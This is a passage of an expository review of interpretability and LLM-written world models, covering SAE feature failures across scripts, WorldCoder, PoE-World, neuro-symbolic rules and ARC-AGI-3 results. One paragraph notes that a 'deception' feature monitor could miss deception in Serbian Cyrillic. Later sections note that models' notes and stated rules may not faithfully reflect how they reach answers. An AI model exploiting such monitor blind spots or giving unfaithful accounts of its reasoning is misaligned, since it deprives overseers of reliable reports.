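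| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

One feature, labeled "Olympic athletes", responded to every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic.

The comparison between English and Serbian exaggerates the problem, because Karne chose features that already worked in English and Russian. The comparison between the two alphabets avoids this bias and shows a clear gap at the deeper layer. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text the model saw most often in training, and Serbian Cyrillic is rare on the web. The model may still understand these sentences, because a more general feature could have responded in place of the missing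 one.

Features can also fail to transfer from one kind of text to another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) mentions a refusal feature that researchers had identified in chat data and that did not generalise to web text. Other features transfer beyond the kind of data they were learned from. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, reports that features learned only from text also responded to images. One feature responded both to discussions of security vulnerabilities and to code containing them. The researchers call these observations very preliminary.

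In a system with explicit rules, a wrong label can change what the system does, as it did for the car that confused pedestrians with red lights. The label of an SAE feature plays no part in the language model's computation, so correcting it doesn't change the model's answers. A wrong label can still mislead people who rely on it. Someone who monitors a model with a feature labeled "deception" could miss deception in Serbian, because the label doesn't show which languages the feature fails to cover.

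### Discovery without better prediction

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they concern only uses where people already know which concept they want, such as detecting harmful intent or steering a chatbot towards talking about a bridge. In those cases, people can train a probe for the concept or write a prompt. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. Concept bottleneck models cannot help with this because somebody has to choose their concepts before training.

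In one example, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the features that best predicted how many readers each headline attracted, and had a language model name those features. Each name became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several others, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

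An unreliable feature does less harm when it is used only to suggest a hypothesis. Researchers can then mark which headlines contain the concept and test the hypothesis without the SAE. If the feature missed half of the relevant headlines, the test can still give the right answer, whereas a monitor that relied on the same feature would miss half of the cases.

Features can also suggest how a model reaches an answer. In another of Peng and colleagues' examples, a language model wrote a couplet with lines ending in "grab it" and "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Researchers then confirmed this by intervention. They would have had no reason to use a probe for "rabbit" unless they already suspected such a plan.

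Discovery may not require SAEs. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found that one of the best features responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, so a classifier could succeed without learning anything about style. Another feature helped reveal that many sentences in a standard grammar dataset were mislabelled. The researchers could find both problems with ordinary logistic regression by looking at the texts that triggered its strongest responses. They still saw an advantage in having many separate features to inspect, because a single classifier combines everything it uses into one score.

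Smith and colleagues found a similar problem in their own data. An SAE feature for question marks separated harmless from harmful requests very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other differences in format before comparing SAEs with linear probes, and doubted they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone. The linear probe outperformed the SAEs with a score of 0.999, but on data that the SAEs had helped to correct.

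## Language models that write the rules

People have to name an SAE feature after training, and the name may be wrong. Language models can also express knowledge as programs, which people can read from the start. This changes the choice between symbols and learned features, because a neural network trained on text and code now writes the kind of rule that people used to write by hand. The rule runs outside the network, so a computer can test it against observations and a person can edit it.

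### Observe, write, test, revise, plan

FunSearch used a language model to write a policy for the sparse maze. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had GPT-4 write a world model in Python instead, so that a planner could use it for many goals. The agent receives each state as a list of objects with names, positions and properties, such as whether a door is locked. It then works in a loop:

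1. The agent takes some random actions and records the state before and after each one, along with any reward.
2. From a sample of these records, the language model writes one function that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward.
3. The agent runs both functions on all its records to find wrong predictions.
4. If there are any, the language model receives the program and the records it got wrong, and corrects the code.
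5. A planner uses the program to find actions that lead to the goal. The agent takes the first of these, records the result and returns to step 3.

The program must also predict that the agent can reach its goal. If the agent has to open a door and has never earned a reward, the program might predict that touching the key earns one. This prediction may be false, but it sends the agent towards the key, much as DOORMAX's optimism about untried actions led it to explore.

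Tang and colleagues proved that an agent exploring this way reaches its goal within D × (K + 1) actions, given a perfect planner and a set of candidate programs that includes the correct one. D is the number of actions between the two states furthest apart. K is the size of the largest set of records in which none is redundant. A record is redundant if every candidate program that fits the others also fits it. If D is 20 and K is 9, the limit is 200 actions.

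### Revising one rule

In AlfWorld, a simulated household, the agent learned that a robot cannot take things out of a closed container. A simplified version shows how the correction works. Suppose the first program contains this rule:

> IF the robot is where an object is, THEN "pick up" puts the object in its hand.

The robot tries to take an apple from a closed fridge, and nothing happens. At least two revisions would explain the failure. One adds the condition "AND the object is not in a fridge", and the other adds "AND any container around the object is open". The agent tests each version against its records:

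| Recorded attempt | Result | First rule | "Not in a fridge" | "Container is open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on a table | picked up | right | right | right |
| Apple in a closed fridge | nothing | wrong | right | right |
| Egg in an open fridge | picked up | right | wrong | right |

If the agent has never tried the egg, both revisions pass. The choice then depends on what the language model learned about containers from text. Schema Networks had no background knowledge and could only compare rules by their fit to the data and their length. Explanation-based learning took its background knowledge from a written domain theory, which a person could check. Nobody can check the language model's background knowledge in the same way, so the agent has to test each proposal.

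### What WorldCoder's programs transferred

Tang and colleagues tested transfer on a series of small grid games much like the room with the yellow key. The agent first learned to walk to a green square, and then revised the same program for each new task:

| Next task | What was new | What the agent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use a key to open a door and reach the goal | keys and doors | some further play |
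| Open the door | the goal | no further play |
| Fetch a green ball | the goal and how objects behave | some further play |
| Pick up a red box | how objects behave | some further play |

The agent needed more episodes when it had to learn each game from scratch. The method was the same in both conditions, so the difference was due to the earlier programs. Requiring that the goal be reachable also helped. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a new reward function without this requirement, nothing caught GPT-4's mistakes, so the agent struggled to follow new instructions.

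In Sokoban, WorldCoder wrote a usable world model within 50 actions and applied it to levels with more boxes, while deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. The 50 actions don't include GPT-4's training, which almost certainly covered Sokoban, so this comparison has the same problem as a transfer ratio that leaves out training on the source task. Knowing about the game was not enough to play it well, since ReAct, a method in which a language model chooses every move, solved only 15% of basic levels. WorldCoder also learned a version with teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, a rule it could not have copied from ordinary Sokoban.

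All this depended on a clean list of objects and a world without chance events. WorldCoder also writes one program for everything, which becomes hard to repair as the world gets more complicated.

### Thousands of lines in small pieces

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones, each covering one regularity. For example, one might predict that a player who presses "left" on a platform moves left at speed 2. Each program gives a probability for every possible value of a property, and the system multiplies them:

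p(next value) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next value)^θᵢ

The weight θᵢ determines how much program i counts. Suppose the player presses "left" while touching a wall. Program A gives a speed of −2 a probability of 0.8, and 0 and +2 a probability of 0.1 each. Program B, which covers walls, gives 0 a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1. If A has weight 1 and B has weight 2, the products are:

| Speed | A × B² | Share of total |
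|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 | 11% |
| 0 | 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064 | 88% |
| +2 | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 1% |

The model predicts that the player will probably stop. A program whose condition is not met gives every value the same probability, so it has no effect. The system fits the weights to the observations and deletes programs with weights below 0.01. It can therefore remove a bad program without anyone rewriting the others.

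Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids a skull to reach a key worth 100 points. For each game, the system began with a demonstration of under 1,000 frames. The altered version of Pong had three balls and three enemies, and the altered version of Montezuma's Revenge had a new map with more skulls.

| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma | Altered Montezuma |
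|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder, same planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World's scores barely changed in the altered games, although it still lost at Pong. PPO played the original Pong much better after 20 million steps. For the altered games, PPO started from a network already trained for 20 million steps on the original game, but it scored only −18.7 in altered Pong after 100,000 more steps.

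The perfect scores in Montezuma's Revenge overstate how reliable the agent was. It reached the key in five of nine planning attempts on the original map and four of nine on the new one, and the researchers counted repeated attempts with the same world model as part of training. The agent could also practise for up to 3,000 steps, so the test was not strictly zero-shot. The researchers tested only two games because they had to repair the object detector by hand for each one.

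WorldCoder and PoE-World both write Python, so using symbols cannot explain the gap between them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues attribute it to dividing the knowledge into parts, and point out that neural networks can be divided into parts too. WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map, while PoE-World's had more than 4,000 lines. A person can read any one of PoE-World's small rules, but each prediction depends on all the rules that apply and their weights, so reading one rule is not enough to explain why the model predicts that a particular jump will succeed.

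### Rules that correct a language model

Some environments are hard to describe completely in code. A program can check that clicking "buy" ends a shopping session, but it can't easily predict the full text of an unfamiliar product page. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) combines a small language model with Python rules that cover only part of what happens.

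The language model gives each candidate for the next state a probability pᵢ. The rules score the same candidates, usually between −1 and 1, and the system adds up the weighted scores to get Eᵢ. It then chooses the candidate with the highest value of

pᵢ × exp(γEᵢ), where γ = 1 + the largest log pᵢ − the smallest log pᵢ.

Suppose the language model gives an impossible state a probability of 0.99 and the correct one 0.01. A rule with weight 1 scores the impossible state −1 and the correct one 0. The adaptive scale γ is about 5.6 here, so the impossible state's value falls to 0.99 × e^−5.6, or about 0.004, which is below 0.01. With γ fixed at 1, it would fall only to 0.36 and the impossible state would still be chosen. The adaptive scale lets a strong rule override the language model however high a probability the model gives the impossible state. Fixing γ at 1 cut average accuracy from 82.7%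 to 70.1% with one language model and from 83.7% to 73.9% with another.

GPT-5-mini writes the rules from groups of similar mistakes, and the system keeps a rule only if it improves accuracy on a separate development set. The system also uses the rules to choose training examples for the small language model. It keeps every example that no rule applies to and samples the others in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of rules that apply. This selection left 35–60% of the training data.

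The test consisted of multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a science simulation, an online shop and a crafting game. The table gives accuracy in percent for models with about 1 billion (Llama) and 4 billion (Qwen) parameters.

| Test and model | Trained on all examples | Trained on selected examples | Selected examples plus rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, Llama | 64.4 | 61.7 | 68.3 |
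| ScienceWorld, Qwen | 68.3 | 68.5 | 71.0 |
| WebShop, Llama | 47.5 | 45.9 | 92.2 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 47.3 | 46.1 | 92.6 |
| PlanCraft, Llama | 80.5 | 75.4 | 87.7 |
| PlanCraft, Qwen | 90.1 | 85.1 | 88.4 |

The combined system beat training on all the data in five of six settings. The selected examples alone beat it in only one, by 0.2 points, so the gain came from the rules rather than from choosing better examples. In the online shop, the rules alone scored about 91%, and the language model added little. A fairer comparison would give the same rules to the model trained on all the data, to show how much the selection helps or hurts.

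The rules worked much better as code than as text in a prompt. WALL-E, an earlier method that puts rules into the language model's prompt, scored about 46% in the online shop with the fine-tuned models, no better than those models did without any rules. A readable rule in the prompt therefore does not explain an answer unless the model follows it. The executable rules always affect the score, and a person can trace how much, but the language model's probabilities remain opaque. The rules are also specific to each environment, so these results concern new situations in a familiar environment, not transfer to a different one.

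### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation more directly. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions this takes compared with first-time human players.

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that no leading model scored above 0.50% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, studied 160 games played by the two models that spring. Some of the failures were failures of transfer, in which the models applied ideas from familiar games that did not fit, or finished an early level without learning a rule they could use on later ones.

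Scores then rose quickly. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.7% and GPT-6.2 reached 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The November scores are probably from adapted setups too, because the same list shows 99.95% for GPT-6.

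GPT-6 Astra did not need runnable programs to get its scores. ARC Prize found that the model kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", records planned changes to two coloured mechanisms. The notes list objects, rules and plans, much like the table of objects in the grid room, but no computer runs them. In a separate test where it could run code, the model did write programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, then others for combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

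The model's notes probably give readers an incomplete account of how it plays. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot see, and condenses long conversations. The same model scored 37 points higher with these additions, so the notes probably left out much of what it needed to play well.

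### Does writing a program help?

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a Python model of each game, checks it against past observations, simplifies it and plans with it. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) examines which parts mattered by comparing four versions on the same games, scored on a scale from 0 to 100. The first kept its world model only as text. The second also had to maintain a program, the third received regular requests to simplify that program, and the fourth had to make the program reproduce every recorded screen exactly.

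| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Having to maintain a program lowered the score in three of the four rows. The checked program always scored highest, sometimes by very little, and used about two to three times as much compute as text. It also came with templates and tools that the others lacked, so the checks may not explain all of its advantage. Using a stronger model or more reasoning usually mattered more than the form of the world model. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, text scored 96.0 and the checked program 98.8.

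The text version could still write and run temporary code, so the comparison is not between programs and language alone. Each version played each game only once. The public games were already available when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the training data for both models could have included them. In ARC Prize's own tests, which used hidden games and a different setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%.

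A program can match every past observation and still predict the next one wrongly. In one game, the checked version with GPT-5.5 scored 4.8 at extra high effort, while the text version scored 90.6. Rodionov calls this tunnel vision, in which the agent keeps working from a mistaken idea. To counter this, a later version prompted the agent to look for overlooked evidence after repeated failures.

### Does the stated rule explain the answer?

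A language model can also state a rule in words and give an answer without running any program. The rule may be a good description of the answer, a different rule that happens to agree with it, or wrong. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

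The researchers, who include Melanie Mitchell, asked three models for both the output grid and the rule. They then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed listing the least frequent colour codes and choosing the second smallest. A made-up pair of inputs shows how the two rules can agree and then come apart:

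| Colour codes in the input | Colour in the middle | Second-smallest code |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 7 | 2 | 4 |

Claude's rule gave the correct output in the puzzle, so it would have passed a test that checked only answers. The rule is readable and fits the examples, but it would fail if the colours changed. It also relies on the numerical order of the colour codes, which should not matter because the codes are only arbitrary names for colours.

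With text input, OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73.0% for people, but the best models' rules captured the intended concepts considerably less often than people's did. Part of this gap may come from the input, because people saw coloured pictures rather than codes that could be put in order. With pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% when it could run Python. Still, a substantial share of the models' rules for pictures captured the right concept, so the models often recognised a pattern but could not apply it correctly. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with pictures.

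Beger and colleagues also checked whether each output followed the model's stated rule. It did in over 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the output was correct. The rules are therefore useful evidence about how the models solved the puzzles, but this consistency does not prove that the rules are faithful explanations. A model could produce the grid in some other way and then write a rule that fits it, just as ProPublica's model could match COMPAS without working the same way. A stronger test would swap the colour codes and check whether the model's answer changes as its stated rule predicts.

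WorldCoder avoids this problem for its actions, because the planner chooses them by running the written rule. The rule about closed containers is therefore the actual reason the robot opens the fridge before reaching for the apple. A rule about fridges would have fitted the same failure, and GPT-4's reason for proposing the one about containers instead remains hidden in the network's weights.
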